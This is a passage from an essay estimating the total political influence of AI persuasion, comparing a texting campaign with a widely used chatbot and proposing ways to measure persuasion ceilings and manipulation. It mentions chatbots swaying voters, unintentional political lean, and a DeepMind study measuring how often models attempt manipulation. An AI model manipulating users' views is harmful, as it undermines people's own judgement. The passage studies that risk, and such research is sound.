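|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting campaign | 1.1 million | 0.9% | 13 | 40% | 51,000 |
| Same campaign, persuader twice as good | 1.1 million | 0.9% | 26 | 40% | 103,000 |
| Widely used chatbot | 100 million | 5% | 5 | 40% | 10,000,000 |

The chatbot has less than half the campaign's effect on each person but nearly 200 times the campaign's total influence. Even if no persuader could move anyone by more than 13 points, the campaign's total influence could grow about 25,000-fold before it had engaged 250 million people. Total influence also has a ceiling, because the number of people is finite, but that ceiling may be very far off.

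The first row is probably too high, because many people who reply to a text don't go on to have a long conversation. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a company that sells AI texting says 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. By these figures, 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people contacted have a long conversation. If a fifth of the Wisconsin replies led to a long conversation and the rest changed nothing, the campaign's total would fall from 51,000 to about 10,000.

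The factors can also affect each other. A campaign that texts more people may reach many who are less interested, which would lower the share who engage. People who choose to engage may be unusually easy to persuade, or may already agree.

Influence on this scale can be unintentional. According to *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. A popular chatbot with a slight political lean could have a large total influence even if few of its users noticed any change in their opinions.

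### When a few people change a lot

An average effect can also hide large differences between people. Futurism describes research in which a chatbot swayed about one voter in 25. Suppose the average shift in an experiment is 4 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved by 4 points, which would change few votes, or one person in 25 may have moved from 0 to 100 while nobody else moved.

The average could also barely change while AI became far more persuasive to a minority. Suppose an old model and a new one both move 98 per cent of people by 10 points, but the new model moves the other 2 per cent by 60 points instead of 20. The average rises only from 10.2 to 11.0, which is within the margin of error of many experiments. Yet if a million people talked to the new model, it would move 20,000 of them by 60 points.

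An experiment with 1,000 people would include only about 20 members of this minority. Some other people's ratings would also jump because they misread a question or answered carelessly. Testing the same people again on a different issue would help separate the two groups, since people who are generally easy to persuade should move a long way again, and most careless answers should not repeat. This test would miss anyone who is easy to persuade on only one issue.

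### What to measure

The best way to look for a ceiling on persuasion would be to test models from one family, post-trained in the same way, over as wide a range of computing power as possible. Suppose researchers tested four models in the example with two curves and wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend. They would need about 16 times as many participants per model as it takes to get a standard error of 0.5 if the models were one step apart (*d* = 0 to 3), but only about twice as many as it takes to get that standard error if they were two steps apart (*d* = 0 to 6). But even the smallest model should be able to argue coherently. Otherwise the curve may bend because the larger models have learned to stay on topic.

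Researchers could also report the share of people who moved by more than, say, 30 points, and contact everyone again several months later. Campaigns could publish how many people replied and how many stayed for a real conversation. With these figures and the average effect, a forecaster would have most of what they need to estimate total influence.

Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well a model's manipulation works (efficacy) and how often the model attempts it (propensity). Its researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a baseline without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. Propensity is worth tracking even if efficacy reaches a ceiling, because a model that attempts manipulation twice as often could do about twice as much harm.

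For jokes and stories, researchers could keep a fixed collection of the best human work and have new audiences rate it every year alongside the latest AI work. Raters would choose their own numbers, as Stevens's volunteers did. Each audience should include people who rarely read AI writing, so that researchers don't mistake boredom with its style for a ceiling.
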